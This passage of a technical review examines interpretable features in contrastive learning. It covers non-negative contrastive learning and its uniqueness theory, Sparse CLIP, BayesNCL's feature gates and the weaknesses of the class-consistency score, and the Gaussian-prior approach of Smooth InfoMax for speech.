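where P(x, x′) is the probability of drawing the two crops as a positive pair and P(x) is the probability of drawing x at all. If one photograph could yield both crops, the entry is positive. For a crop of a dog's face and a crop of a car door it is practically zero.

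Suppose we try to reproduce each entry from the features, using √(P(x)P(x′)) f(x)·f(x′) as the approximation. The squared error for one entry is

A(x, x′)² − 2P(x, x′) f(x)·f(x′) + P(x)P(x′) (f(x)·f(x′))²

Summing this over all pairs of crops gives the total error. The A(x, x′)² term does not depend on the network. The term containing P(x, x′) becomes −2 times the average dot product over positive pairs, and the term containing P(x)P(x′) becomes the average squared dot product over independent pairs. The total error is therefore the spectral contrastive loss plus a constant.

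Minimising the loss amounts to factorising the table, that is, finding a matrix F, with a row √P(x) f(x) for each crop x, such that FFᵀ is as close to the table as possible. Nobody could write this table down, but training only requires sampled pairs. As with any such factorisation, F is unique at best up to a rotation. This did not matter to HaoChen and colleagues, who wanted guarantees for linear probes, which a rotation does not affect.

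Statisticians have long used non-negative matrix factorisation, in which the factors cannot contain negative numbers. In 1999, Lee and Seung applied it to photographs of faces and obtained features that each covered one region of the face. Components found without this constraint had no such clear meaning. Non-negativity can therefore produce interpretable parts without a contrastive loss.

The entries of the contrastive table come from probabilities, so none are negative, and Wang and colleagues could apply the same constraint to it. The derivation above applies unchanged, so the spectral loss with non-negative features is equivalent to non-negative matrix factorisation of the table. They enforce the constraint with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, at the output of the projector. This takes one line in their published code, *non_neg* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues,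 2024).

The equivalence is exact only for the spectral loss, but most of the experiments use InfoNCE. In a check on CIFAR-10, the spectral loss also produced sparser and less correlated features.

### What non-negativity rules out

The smallest example has two possible inputs, a picture of a dog and a picture of a car. They are equally common, and each positive pair consists of the same picture twice. The dog pair and the dog picture each have probability 1/2, so the table's dog–dog entry is 0.5/√(0.5 × 0.5) = 1. The car–car entry is also 1 and the others are 0, so the table is the 2 by 2 identity matrix. One factorisation gives the dog the row (1, 0) and the car the row (0, 1).

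Turning both rows by an angle θ gives:

dog = (cos θ, sin θ), car = (−sin θ, cos θ)

The dot products are the same at every rotation angle θ, so without the non-negativity constraint every angle is equally good. With the constraint, sin θ and −sin θ must both be at least zero, so sin θ must be zero. Since cos θ cannot be negative either, θ must be zero. We can still swap the two axes, but that only changes the order of the features.

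Non-negativity also tends to produce zeros. When features can be negative, terms in a dot product can cancel. For example, the dot product of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is 0, even though both features are active in both vectors. With non-negative features, the dot product is 0 only if no feature is active in both images, so when the loss pushes unrelated images apart, it pushes them to activate different features.

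### The optimal features and when they are unique

To find the optimal features for realistic data, Wang and colleagues assume that the data contain hidden groups, called latent classes, such as spaniels. Each positive pair arises by choosing a latent class c with probability P(c) and drawing two crops from it independently. With as many features as latent classes, an optimal solution is then

f_c(x) = P(c | x) / √P(c)

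Each feature is the probability that the crop belongs to one class, divided by the square root of that class's share of the data. If spaniels make up 1% of the data, a crop that certainly shows a spaniel has the value 1/√0.01 = 10 on the spaniel feature and 0 on every other feature. If terriers also make up 1%, a crop that is equally likely to show a spaniel or a terrier has the value 5 on both features.

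This is optimal because the features reproduce every entry of the table exactly. The probability of a positive pair is the sum over classes of P(c)P(x | c)P(x′ | c). By Bayes' rule, this equals P(x)P(x′) times the sum over classes of P(c | x)P(c | x′)/P(c), which is the dot product of the two feature vectors.

Such features would also make classifiers easy to explain. If the label "dog" covers several breeds and no breed belongs to two labels, a linear classifier can get the probability of "dog" by adding up the probabilities of the dog breeds and giving every other feature zero weight. Wang and colleagues prove that no classifier could do better than this one.

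For the solution to be unique, every latent class also needs at least one unambiguous example, a crop that certainly belongs to it. Any other perfect solution must equal this one multiplied by an orthogonal matrix T (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection). An unambiguous spaniel has a single non-zero feature, so multiplying its vector by T gives a multiple of one row of T. The new vector cannot contain negative values, so neither can that row. Since every class has such an example, T has no negative entries. The rows of T are at right angles to one another, and non-negative rows can be at right angles only if no two are non-zero in the same column. Each row therefore contains a single 1, and T only reorders the features.

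Without unambiguous examples, some freedom to rotate the representation can remain. Suppose two classes are equally common, and the clearest crops of each class belong to it with probability 0.8 and to the other with 0.2. Their vectors are proportional to (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), each about 14 degrees from the nearest axis. We can rotate all the vectors together by up to about 14 degrees in either direction without making any value negative or changing the loss.

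Separate classes are the easiest case for the non-negative theorem but a problem for tri-factor contrastive learning. The condition that all weights differ fails in the dog-and-car example, where the optimal weights for both features are 1. It also fails whenever latent classes do not overlap, whatever their sizes, which leaves the tri-factor solution free to rotate.

### How realistic the assumptions are

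Earlier theories of contrastive learning assumed that two crops of one photograph are independent draws from a class such as "spaniel". HaoChen and colleagues objected that the crops are independent only once we know the original photograph, since both probably show the same dog on the same lawn in the same light.

Wang and colleagues reply that latent classes can be much finer than ordinary labels. In the extreme case, each photograph is its own latent class. This makes the independence assumption true but the theorem much less interesting, because a feature would then mean "this crop probably comes from photograph 4,012", and the network would need one feature for every photograph. Their ImageNet-100 network has 2,048 features, which is far too few. With broad classes, the features would be meaningful but the assumption would be false. A real network will find a grouping somewhere in between,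 and the theorem does not determine which one.

The theorem also assumes exactly as many features as classes. Wang and colleagues suggest setting any surplus features to zero, which gives an optimal solution, but not the only one. A network with a spare feature could split "spaniel" across two features, each with about 0.71 times the original value. Because 0.71² + 0.71² ≈ 1, all dot products would stay the same, and no feature value would be negative. Both features would still respond only to spaniels, so the solution would be just as readable.

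To look for unambiguous examples, Wang and colleagues counted the active features of images in CIFAR-10. About 70% of images had fewer than 20 active features. The lowest count was two, found in 16 images. They attribute the lack of single-feature images to noisy training and consider the assumption approximately true, but the theorem strictly requires at least one such image per class. Split features could be part of the reason, since even a clear image of a spaniel would then activate two features.

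They also tested the theory more directly, using pairs for which the independence assumption holds by design. Each positive pair came from different CIFAR-10 images with the same label, so the ten labels served as the latent classes. The non-negative network concentrated its activity in ten features, as the theory predicts, while an ordinary contrastive network spread its activity much more evenly. The theory seems to describe training well when labels define the pairs. Pairs made from ordinary crops fit the assumption less neatly, and *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (2026) argues that content common to many classes, such as backgrounds, creates a conflict within the non-negative objective.

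### Zeros and dead features

Most of the experiments compare SimCLR with and without the ReLU on ResNet-18, a small image network, so they test the effect of the non-negativity constraint, not the effect of the contrastive loss.

For a typical CIFAR-10 test image, about 90% of the non-negative features were zero, compared with practically none of the ordinary features. Wang and colleagues excluded features that were zero for every image, so these did not inflate the figure. The non-negative features were also less correlated with one another, and the images that activated a given feature more often belonged to the same class.

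A more traditional way to get zeros in the features is to penalise the sum of their absolute values. Wang and colleagues tried this with the spectral loss on CIFAR-10.

| | Linear probe accuracy (%) | Features equal to zero (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral loss | 88.0 | 0.00 |
| With absolute-value penalty | 87.2 | 0.03 |
| With ReLU | 88.6 | 69.65 |

The ReLU is clearly the easier way to get exact zeros. However, this count includes only values below 0.00001, and training with a penalty tends to make features small rather than exactly zero. The table also covers only one penalty strength and does not measure whether people can understand the features or whether the features match class labels. The penalised features might therefore be more readable than one would guess from their 0.03%.

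If a feature's value before the ReLU is negative for every image, its output is always zero and it receives no gradient that could change this. Wang and colleagues give an example in which this happened to 86 of 512 dimensions. To address this, they keep the ReLU's output but compute the gradient as if the function were GELU, a smoother alternative that has a gradient for negative inputs. This made the features more diverse on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but worked less well than a plain ReLU on ImageNet-100, so their code uses the plain one there.

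### SEPIN: what each feature adds

Real photographs have no list of true factors against which to check features. Wang and colleagues therefore used SEPIN, a score that does not need one. Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, defined it in terms of the information lost when one feature is removed:

score of feature i = I(input; all features) − I(input; all features except i)

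Here I is mutual information. Suppose two features are identical dog detectors and a third detects cars. Removing one dog detector loses no information, so each scores 0, while the car detector gets a positive score. SEPIN@k is the average score of the k highest-scoring features.

To score highly, a feature must be informative and carry information that the others lack. It does not have to correspond to any human concept; Do and Tran treat that as a separate property with its own measures. A feature that responds to both dogs and bridges could score highly if no other feature carried the same information.

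These are the results on ImageNet-100, multiplied by 100.

| | SEPIN@1 | SEPIN@10 | SEPIN@100 | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Non-negative | 7.43 | 5.93 | 3.87 | 0.48 |

The best feature scores more than eight times as high with the constraint, yet the average over all features is almost the same. Since the network has 2,048 features, we can calculate that the top 100 account for about 39% of the total score with the constraint and about 7% without it. The other 1,948 average about 0.31 with the constraint and 0.46 without it. So the constraint seems to concentrate distinct information in fewer features without adding to the total.

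SEPIN@100 is probably the most helpful of these figures, and it rises more than fivefold. The average over all features does not change, but that is not in itself a failure. Do and Tran advise against using this average because spare features that contain noise lower a network's score. They offer a version weighted by how informative each feature is, which would have been useful here. The score for the best single feature is not very representative either.

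The scores are also rough estimates, because Wang and colleagues computed both terms using the InfoNCE lower bound, and the difference between two lower bounds is not necessarily close to the true difference. In practice, the score measures how much worse the contrastive matching becomes without the feature.

They also tested the method on dSprites, the artificial images with known factors. They measured the mutual information gap, which compares the most informative feature for each factor with the second most informative and has a maximum of 1. It rose from 0.037 to 0.065, which is still very low. They suggest that SimCLR's usual distortions may not suit such images. Another possible reason is that the theory predicts features for latent classes, whereas a factor such as horizontal position varies smoothly and does not define natural classes.

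### Keeping a quarter of the features

If a few features carry most of the distinct information, it should be possible to discard the rest. On ImageNet-100, Wang and colleagues ranked 2,048 features by expected activation and kept the top 512. A feature's expected activation is its average value over the training images after each image's vector has been rescaled to length 1. In the table, retrieval measures how well the ten images most similar to a query match the query's class.

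| Features kept | Probe accuracy, ordinary (%) | Probe accuracy, non-negative (%) | Retrieval, ordinary | Retrieval, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 | 66.8 | 68.9 | 10.9 | 14.2 |
| Random 512 | 66.2 | 64.3 | 10.0 | 8.2 |
| 512 most active | 66.5 | 68.9 | 10.2 | 14.2 |

With only the most active quarter of its features, the non-negative network performed as well on both tasks as it did with all of them. When a new classifier used the features on stylised images, accuracy fell only from 19.9% to 19.8%. Using fewer features could save storage and computing time in a large image search.

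The random selection is more informative about the features themselves. It hardly affected the ordinary network but lowered the non-negative network's probe accuracy by 4.6 points and its retrieval score by more than 40%. The choice of which quarter of the features to keep matters more when information sits in particular features than when it is spread over all of them, so this result is good evidence that the constraint ties information to the axes. An ordinary linear probe on all the features could not detect this.

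But being able to discard features does not mean that the remaining ones are interpretable. Many of the discarded features respond to only a few images, so the result arises partly because the non-negative network makes little use of much of its output.

### Which layer the tests used

The ReLU acts on the projector's output. Wang and colleagues used that output for the example images, the SEPIN scores and the feature selection. For their main classification tests, they discarded the projector, as is usual, and used the encoder's output.

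| Encoder output | Ordinary (%) | Non-negative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, linear probe | 68.7 | 69.4 |
| ImageNet-100, fine-tuning | 77.3 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR-100, linear probe | 58.6 | 59.7 |
| CIFAR-10, linear probe | 87.6 | 87.8 |

The gains are small. On the ImageNet-100 probe, the difference is 0.7 points, and the standard deviation over three runs is 0.3 for each network. The table supports the claim that the constraint does not harm the encoder, but it contains no evidence that the encoder's own features become more readable. The readability tests and the main accuracy tests use different vectors.

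There is also reason to doubt that readability carries over to the encoder. A ResNet encoder's output is already non-negative, since its last block ends in a ReLU and the network then averages over positions in the image, but ordinary contrastive encoders are still hard to read. The argument for non-negativity requires the constraint to apply where the loss takes its dot products, and the encoder's output passes through the projector before reaching that point.

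Keeping the projector gives readable features but somewhat lower accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with the spectral loss, a linear probe on the non-negative network reached 88.6% accuracy with the encoder's output and 86.2% with the projector's.

The constraint can also improve accuracy without a contrastive loss between images. Wang and colleagues applied a ReLU to the features and class weights of a classifier trained with cross-entropy, and its accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose from 76.1% to 78.6%. However, they reported only accuracy and training speed for this classifier, so we still do not know whether its features became as readable as the contrastive ones.

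### Non-negative features in CLIP

The mismatch between layers is less of a problem for CLIP. To classify an image without further training, users compare its vector with those of possible captions, in the same layer where the contrastive loss applies. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) added a ReLU to that layer, made it 72 times wider (55,296 features), and trained the model on 2.2 billion image–caption pairs.

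On average, only 0.66% of the sparse model's features were active. Its average accuracy on six image classification tests was 75.6%, against 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP model that Qin and colleagues trained for comparison. On ImageNet itself, its accuracy was slightly lower, at 77.1% against 78.0%. It was also worse at matching images with captions, ranking the right image first for 43.7% of captions, against 45.5% for the ordinary model. The researchers suspect that the sparse model concentrates on the main subject of an image, while captions often mention several things.

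In smaller experiments, adding a ReLU without the extra features lowered accuracy, as expected if each feature stands for one latent class and there are more classes than features.

Because images and text share the same features, Qin and colleagues could name a feature by finding the words that activated it most. One feature responded to words and pictures related to David Beckham. Earlier in training, it had responded to goatees and then to Ryan Gosling. They also connected the image encoder to a language model, changed individual features, and then asked the model what was in the picture. Suppressing "dog" features and boosting "cat" features could make the model describe a dog as a cat, which is evidence that the features affect the output as their names suggest. Stronger changes, or changes to many features at once, often corrupted the answers.

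Qin and colleagues measured readability with Clarity, the average similarity between images that activate the same feature, as judged by OpenAI's original CLIP encoder. On ImageNet, the sparse model scored 0.549, two sparse autoencoders trained on existing CLIP models scored 0.519 and 0.521, and the baseline for the dataset was 0.485. They did not report a score for their own ordinary CLIP model, so the comparison also reflects differences in the models and training data.

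Their wider layer adds 14% to the parameters of the image encoder, and they leave open whether the better classification results come from sparsity or from the extra parameters. Their smaller experiments suggest that extra parameters alone are not enough to improve accuracy, since widening the layer without a ReLU did not improve it.

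## Gating out shared features: BayesNCL and its consistency score

The theory of non-negative contrastive learning is simplest when each image belongs to a single hidden group. But most photographs contain several things, and some, such as sky or grass, appear behind many subjects. In *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning*, Cui, Zhang and Hu argue that these shared features disrupt training. Their method, BayesNCL, adds a small network that can switch off individual features for each image. On ImageNet-100, it more than doubles a score for how closely features follow class labels, though this score also penalises some features that people find easy to understand.

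### One sky behind two subjects

Suppose one photograph shows a bird against a blue sky and another shows a plane against the same sky. Two crops of the bird photograph form a positive pair, so the loss favours higher values of a "sky" feature. The bird and the plane form a negative pair, so the loss also favours lower values. Cui and colleagues call this an optimisation conflict.

The gradient of InfoNCE shows how strong the two forces are. At temperature 1, and ignoring the rescaling of vectors to length 1, the gradient for the sky value of the first bird crop is

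gradient = −(1 − p₊) × sky₊ + p₁ × sky₁ + p₂ × sky₂ + …

Here sky₊ is the partner's sky value, sky₁ and sky₂ are the negatives' values, and each p is the probability the network assigns to that candidate. Training moves the value against the gradient, so the first term raises it and the others lower it.

Suppose the network gives the partner a probability of 0.6, the plane 0.3 and a car in a garage 0.1. The sky feature is 1 for images with sky and 0 for the car. The upward pull on the feature is 0.4 and the downward push is 0.3, which leaves a net pull of 0.1. If we replace the car with a kite in the sky, the push rises to 0.4 and cancels the pull.

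The loss therefore does little to strengthen a feature that most images share, since such a feature does not help to identify the partner. Cui and colleagues make the stronger claim that the gradient averages close to zero but varies a great deal, so the feature oscillates and never becomes clean. They do not prove this, and it does not follow from the cancellation. If every candidate has the same amount of sky, the forces cancel in every batch and the variance is also zero. The gradient can change direction when the amount of sky varies, because it raises the feature if the partner has more sky than the candidates' probability-weighted average and lowers it otherwise. How much this matters in practice is an empirical question.

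### Gradient variance during training

Cui and colleagues looked for the conflict in networks training on CIFAR-100. Every ten epochs, up to epoch 100, they measured how often each feature was active, how much its gradient varied, and its class consistency. To calculate class consistency, they took the images that activate a feature and found the share belonging to the most common class among them. For example, a feature that is active for eight birds and two planes scores 80%. The table gives the range of the rank correlations over the ten checkpoints.

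| Correlation across features | Non-negative | BayesNCL |
|---|---|---|
| Activation frequency and gradient variance | 0.64 to 0.82 | −0.07 to 0.64 |
| Gradient variance and consistency | −0.71 to −0.52 | −0.47 to 0.18 |
| Activation frequency and consistency | −0.91 to −0.86 | −0.95 to −0.79 |

In the non-negative network, features that were active more often had more variable gradients and lower consistency. Gating mostly weakened the two correlations that involve gradient variance, but they fluctuated a lot. The correlation between activation frequency and gradient variance was 0.64 at epoch 80, −0.01 at epoch 90 and 0.56 at epoch 100. The standard training run on CIFAR-100 lasts 200 epochs, so we do not know their final values.

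Some of the correlations would probably appear without any conflict. A feature that is zero after the ReLU usually gets no gradient from that image, so the gradient of a rarely active feature is mostly zero and tends to vary less. The consistency of frequently active features is also limited. Each class makes up 1% of CIFAR-100, so a feature active on 10% of the images cannot score above 10%.

Frequency also seems to explain why features with variable gradients have low consistency. If it fully explained this relationship, the correlation between gradient variance and consistency would be about the product of their correlations with frequency. For the non-negative network at epoch 100, that product is 0.735 × −0.910 = −0.67, close to the reported correlation of −0.64. When we adjust for frequency, the remaining correlation is between −0.08 and 0.16 at all ten checkpoints. We therefore have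 little reason to think that unstable gradients cause low consistency.

An experiment with larger batches fits the explanation better, because averaging over more images should reduce gradient variance. When Cui and colleagues increased the batch size from 256 to 4,096, the consistency of the non-negative network rose from 9.9% to 20.0%, close to BayesNCL's 22.3% at the same size. The rise was not steady, as consistency reached 16.9% at 1,024 but fell to 14.3% at 2,048. Larger batches also provide more negatives and fewer updates per epoch, so reduced variance may not be the reason for the gain.

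Large batches were not a good substitute for gating in practice. The non-negative network's linear probe accuracy was 55.0% at a batch size of 4,096, while BayesNCL reached 60.7% at 256. But BayesNCL's accuracy at 4,096 is not reported, and it might have fallen too.

### How the gates work

BayesNCL processes each image in four steps:

1. The encoder and projector produce a vector of non-negative features.
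2. A two-layer network called the gating head reads this vector and outputs a probability for each feature.
3. Features with a probability above 0.5 keep their value, and the others become zero. The same feature can be on for one image and off for another.
4. InfoNCE compares the features that remain.

With a hard cut-off, a small change in a probability usually leaves the mask of zeros and ones unchanged, so the gating head would get no gradient to train on. BayesNCL therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which applies the hard mask when computing the output but calculates the gradient as if the mask were the probability itself.

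The full loss is

loss = InfoNCE on the gated features + λ × sum of KL(gate probability ‖ ρ)

The KL divergence is zero when a gate's probability equals ρ and grows as the probability moves away from ρ. Its gradient updates only the gating head. When Cui and colleagues let it also update the encoder, consistency on ImageNet-100 fell from 36.1% to 22.3%. They suggest that the encoder then reduces the penalty by suppressing its features in general.

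The BayesNCL paper describes ρ as a sparse prior, which suggests that it keeps most gates closed. However, the paper sets ρ to 0.6 on ImageNet-100 and 0.8 on the CIFAR datasets. Since a gate opens at any probability above 0.5, the divergence term alone would open every gate. The paper's proof that this term switches off common features includes the penalty for an open gate, ln(1/ρ), but omits the penalty for a closed one, ln(1/(1 − ρ)). At ρ = 0.8, the penalty is 0.22 for an open gate and 1.61 for a closed one.

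The pressure to close gates must therefore come mainly from the contrastive loss. Two experiments on CIFAR-100 support this. Priors from 0.1 to 0.4 gave consistency scores of 5.7% to 7.1%, worse than the 9.9% without gates, while priors from 0.5 to 0.9 gave 17.9% to 22.0%. Increasing λ from 0.00003 to 0.00007 reduced consistency from 22.0% to 10.5%, about the level of the ungated network. We would expect this if a stronger pull towards 0.8 left nearly all the gates open.

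The ideal non-negative features that Wang and colleagues derived are already scaled so that each feature's contribution to similarity is divided by how common the feature is. This weakens another argument for the gates, which is that a similarity measure should make this adjustment.

### Results on ImageNet-100

The table compares BayesNCL with simpler methods and with two variants. All of them use ResNet-18 encoders.

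| Method | Class consistency (%) | Linear probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain contrastive | 1.00 | 68.31 |
| Non-negative | 14.93 | 69.63 |
| Non-negative, largest features only | 14.27 | 70.13 |
| BayesNCL with random gates | 11.66 | – |
| BayesNCL with soft gates | 33.15 | 69.87 |
| BayesNCL | 36.14 | 70.44 |

Cui and colleagues emphasise that BayesNCL's consistency is 142.1% higher than the non-negative network's. The gates do not seem to harm classification, since probe accuracy is 0.8 points higher. Image retrieval improved much less than consistency did. With 256 selected features, the share of the five most similar images with the right class rose from 12.6% to 13.1%.

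The third row is meant to test whether setting more features to zero would be enough. This network keeps a fixed number of the largest features for each image, about 1,229 out of 2,048. But most non-negative features are already zero for any given image, so this rule probably removes very little. A better control would keep only as many features as BayesNCL's gates leave active.

The random gates use Gumbel-sigmoid, a relative of Gumbel-softmax, which adds noise to the gates during training. This variant scored below the ungated network. Cui and colleagues think the noise makes the contrastive objective less stable. The benefit of gating therefore depends partly on how the gates are trained.

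Soft gates multiply each feature by its probability instead of by 0 or 1. On CIFAR-100 they scored 8.5%, against 22.0% for hard gates, so Cui and colleagues call hard gating "non-negotiable". On ImageNet-100, however, soft gates achieved about 86% of the improvement that hard gates did. That result does not fit well with the explanation that a partly open gate lets the oscillation continue.

The size of the improvement also depends on the number of features:

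| Consistency on ImageNet-100 (%) | 256 features | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative | 6.73 | 9.74 | 12.11 | 14.93 | 17.58 |
| BayesNCL | 16.15 | 22.81 | 22.31 | 36.14 | 24.92 |

BayesNCL was better at every width, but the advertised gain comes from the most favourable width. At 4,096 features, the gain was 42%. The non-negative network's score rises steadily with width, while BayesNCL's rises and falls, and Cui and colleagues do not report how much consistency varies between training runs. On CIFAR-10 the gain was small, from 53.8% to 56.5%. With the larger ResNet-50 encoder, consistency was lower for both methods, but gating still doubled it, from 6.4% to 13.4%.

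### What the consistency score counts

Wang and colleagues introduced the class-consistency score to compare plain and non-negative features. In Cui and colleagues' version, a feature is active if its absolute value exceeds 0.00001. They calculate each feature's consistency and average it over all features that are active for at least one image.

Imagine a test set of 100 images, with ten from each of ten classes.

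| Feature | Images that activate it | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Strong for dogs, very faint for everything else | all 100, including 10 dogs | 10% |
| The same feature with the faint values set to zero | 10 dogs | 100% |
| Sky | 5 birds, 5 planes, 5 kites, 5 boats | 25% |
| Active on one blurred photograph | 1 dog | 100% |

The first two features are equally good at detecting dogs, but one scores 10% and the other 100%. Plain contrastive features can be positive or negative and are almost never exactly zero, so nearly every image activates every feature. Their consistency is therefore the share of the largest class, which is 10% with ten equal classes and 1% with 100. Cui and colleagues obtained exactly 10.00% and 1.00% at every width they tried. Excellent dog and car detectors with a little background noise would have scored the same, although Cui and colleagues take the result as confirmation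 that plain features cannot line up with meanings.

Plain features do look less readable on tests that avoid this problem. Wang and colleagues displayed the images with the largest values on each feature, so faint values did not affect the result. For plain features, these images often came from quite different classes, while for non-negative features they mostly shared a class.

BayesNCL also did well on a measure that gives little weight to faint values. Cui and colleagues added up each feature's absolute activity within each class and calculated the entropy of these totals, which is lower when fewer classes account for the activity. The average was 4.59 for plain features, 3.28 for non-negative ones and 2.10 for BayesNCL, equivalent to an even spread over about 99, 27 and 8 classes. The threshold alone therefore does not explain the improvement from gating. The comparison with plain features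 is still somewhat unfair, because a feature that is +1 for every animal and −1 for every vehicle would count as evenly spread.

Consistency also ignores how many members of a class a feature misses, so a feature that responds to one dog out of ten can get a perfect score, as the blurred photograph in the last row illustrates. Cluster purity has the same weakness. According to Stanford NLP Group's *Evaluation of clustering*, purity is 1 when every document has its own cluster. Purity at least gives larger clusters more weight, whereas the average consistency counts a feature active on one image as much as one active on a thousand.

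Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found that this can be a serious problem. They examined a similar score for AlexNet, the share of a unit's 60 most activating images that come from one class, and concluded that it overstates selectivity. The most selective units missed many members of their class, responded to many images from other classes, or both. Reporting the share of each class that a feature detects, alongside consistency, would help show whether BayesNCL's features have the same problem.

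### Readable features with low scores

The sky feature in the example scores 25%, even though anyone who saw its images could name it. Network dissection would count this feature as a success, because the 1,197 concepts in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* include colours, materials, textures, parts and scenes as well as objects. Class consistency is high only for features that match a class in the dataset, so a general "dog" feature would score poorly if the dataset had a separate class for each breed.

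In their appendices, Cui and colleagues identify the features of a non-negative network whose activity was spread over the most classes, and show the images that activated them most. One feature responded to grass, another to human faces and bodies, and a third to blue backgrounds such as water, sky and snow. They present these as failures to separate an object from its surroundings, but all three features are interpretable in the ordinary sense because each has a short, accurate description.

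Features that BayesNCL often switches off are similar. One responds to foliage and grass, another to water, mud and riverbanks, and a third to grids, including wire fences, window blinds and computer keyboards. The grid feature is a good example of a visual concept that does not match any object class. Switching off such features may help the network tell objects apart, but it does not make the remaining features easier to understand.

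Class-specific features are not necessarily more useful to a network either. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos trained image classifiers with a penalty against class selectivity. Selective units were largely unnecessary, and reducing selectivity sometimes improved performance. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) also notes that a unit with some information about many classes gets a low selectivity score, as a sky feature would. The experiment used supervised classifiers, so its result may not carry over to contrastive networks.

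In one test, BayesNCL kept information about image backgrounds. Cui and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the frozen features to identify the background in Waterbirds, a set of bird images with land or water backgrounds. Its accuracy was 93.38% with BayesNCL and 93.33% with the non-negative network. But a linear classifier can combine many features, so the test does not show whether BayesNCL still has a single feature that a person would recognise as "water". Cui and colleagues did not ask people to interpret the features in any of the experiments.

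Scores that compare images with a second encoder instead of class labels, such as the monosemanticity score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, might be fairer to a sky feature. To check that score, the researchers showed people the 16 most activating images for each of two features and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. A set of images with blue skies could do well on such a test, but that would depend on whether the encoder and the participants gave more weight to the sky or to the objects in front of it.

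The choice of encoder also affects the score. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that monosemanticity scores were consistently highest when similarity was measured with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3. CLIP tends to give all images similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.52 between images, compared with 0.07 for DINOv3.

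Their alternative needs neither labels nor a second encoder. It counts a feature as active only when it exceeds its average on the training data, which would also solve the problem of faint values in plain contrastive features. It then takes pairs of images that activate the feature and measures how many of their other active features they share. This works well for a "bird wings" feature, since images with wings also tend to contain beaks and feathers. But a bird and a plane may have little in common apart from the sky, so the score would probably penalise a sky feature as well.

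## Smooth InfoMax: a Gaussian prior on speech features

Smooth InfoMax, a method for speech, adds random noise to every feature and penalises features that stand out from the noise, whereas non-negative features and gates work by creating zeros. In *Smooth InfoMax*, Denoodt, de Boer and Oramas (2024) found that this packs information about a recording into fewer dimensions, with a modest loss of accuracy. They also argue that it disentangles the features, so that each dimension captures a different property of the speech. That claim comes from research on autoencoders, and the experiments in *Smooth InfoMax* do not establish it.

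### Greedy InfoMax

Smooth InfoMax extends Greedy InfoMax, which Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019) introduced in *Putting An End to End-to-End*. Greedy InfoMax learns from unlabelled recordings and relies on much of the information in speech changing slowly. Ten milliseconds of speech usually come from the same speaker as the next ten and often belong to the same sound, while a random stretch of another recording may share neither. The network divides each recording into short patches and learns to recognise which patches came soon after a given one.

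The loss is InfoNCE. The positive is the patch k steps later, and the negatives are patches drawn at random from the recordings in the batch. The similarity is not a cosine but

similarity = zₜ₊ₖᵀ Wₖ zₜ

where zₜ is the feature vector for the patch at time t, and Wₖ is a matrix that the network learns for each k.

Ordinary training computes one loss at the end of the network and sends corrections back through every layer. Löwe and colleagues divide the network into a stack of modules and block the corrections between them. Each module takes the output of the module below and minimises its own InfoNCE loss. Engineers can therefore train one module at a time, which reduced memory use by a factor of 2.8 in an image network. For speech, accuracy was only slightly lower than when the whole network was trained together. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, a linear classifier identified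 the speaker out of 251 with 99.4% accuracy after modular training and 99.6% after ordinary training. Accuracy in classifying 41 speech sounds was 62.5% after modular training and 64.9% after ordinary training.

Unlike SimCLR, this design has no projector to discard, so a constraint in the loss applies directly to the features that people would inspect. However, the loss constrains the axes even less than a dot product does. We can stretch and skew the features as well as rotate them, because we can multiply them all by any invertible matrix and adjust Wₖ to keep every similarity the same.

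### Noise and its price

A Greedy InfoMax module gives each patch one fixed vector. A Smooth InfoMax module computes a mean μ and a spread σ for every dimension, and then draws the feature at random:

feature = μ + σ × noise

The noise comes from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each module minimises

loss = InfoNCE on the sampled features + β × penalty

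where the penalty is the KL divergence between the module's distribution and a standard normal. It is a sum over dimensions, and each dimension contributes

½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

The InfoNCE term rewards features that identify neighbouring audio despite the noise. The penalty is zero only if μ is 0 and σ is 1, and a dimension with those values for every patch is pure noise. To carry information, a dimension must vary its mean between patches or reduce its noise, and either change raises the penalty. The penalty is 0.82 when μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, and 3.81 when μ = 2 and σ = 0.1. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) point out in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* that the average penalty is an upper limit on the information that the features can transmit about each input, so β in effect controls how strongly training discourages transmitting information.

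The penalty comes from the β-VAE, a variational autoencoder in which a decoder is trained to reconstruct the input from noisy features. Denoodt and colleagues keep the penalty, replace the reconstruction loss with the contrastive loss, and apply the combined loss to three modules at different depths. They set β to 0.01 for artificial speech and 0.001 for LibriSpeech. These values are not comparable to those in a β-VAE, which are usually above 1, because the main losses have different scales.

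### Two conjectures and a borrowed claim

Denoodt and colleagues offer two conjectures about why the features should be easier to explore. First, the space around the origin may have few gaps, because each patch covers a small cloud of possible feature vectors instead of a single point, and the penalty draws these clouds towards the origin. Second, small steps through the space may only slightly change the content that nearby patches share, because training pushes all the vectors in one cloud to identify the same neighbours. If both are true, someone could alter the features gradually, decode them back into sound, and hear what changes without landing on a meaningless point.

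To illustrate smoothness, the Smooth InfoMax paper trains a decoder on the third module's features and blends the features of two made-up words, "bidi" and "baga". The decoded sound changed gradually and never turned into nonsense. The paper reports no equivalent blend for Greedy InfoMax, whose features might also give a gradual transition because a decoder is itself a continuous function. The result is consistent with the second conjecture but is a weak test of it.

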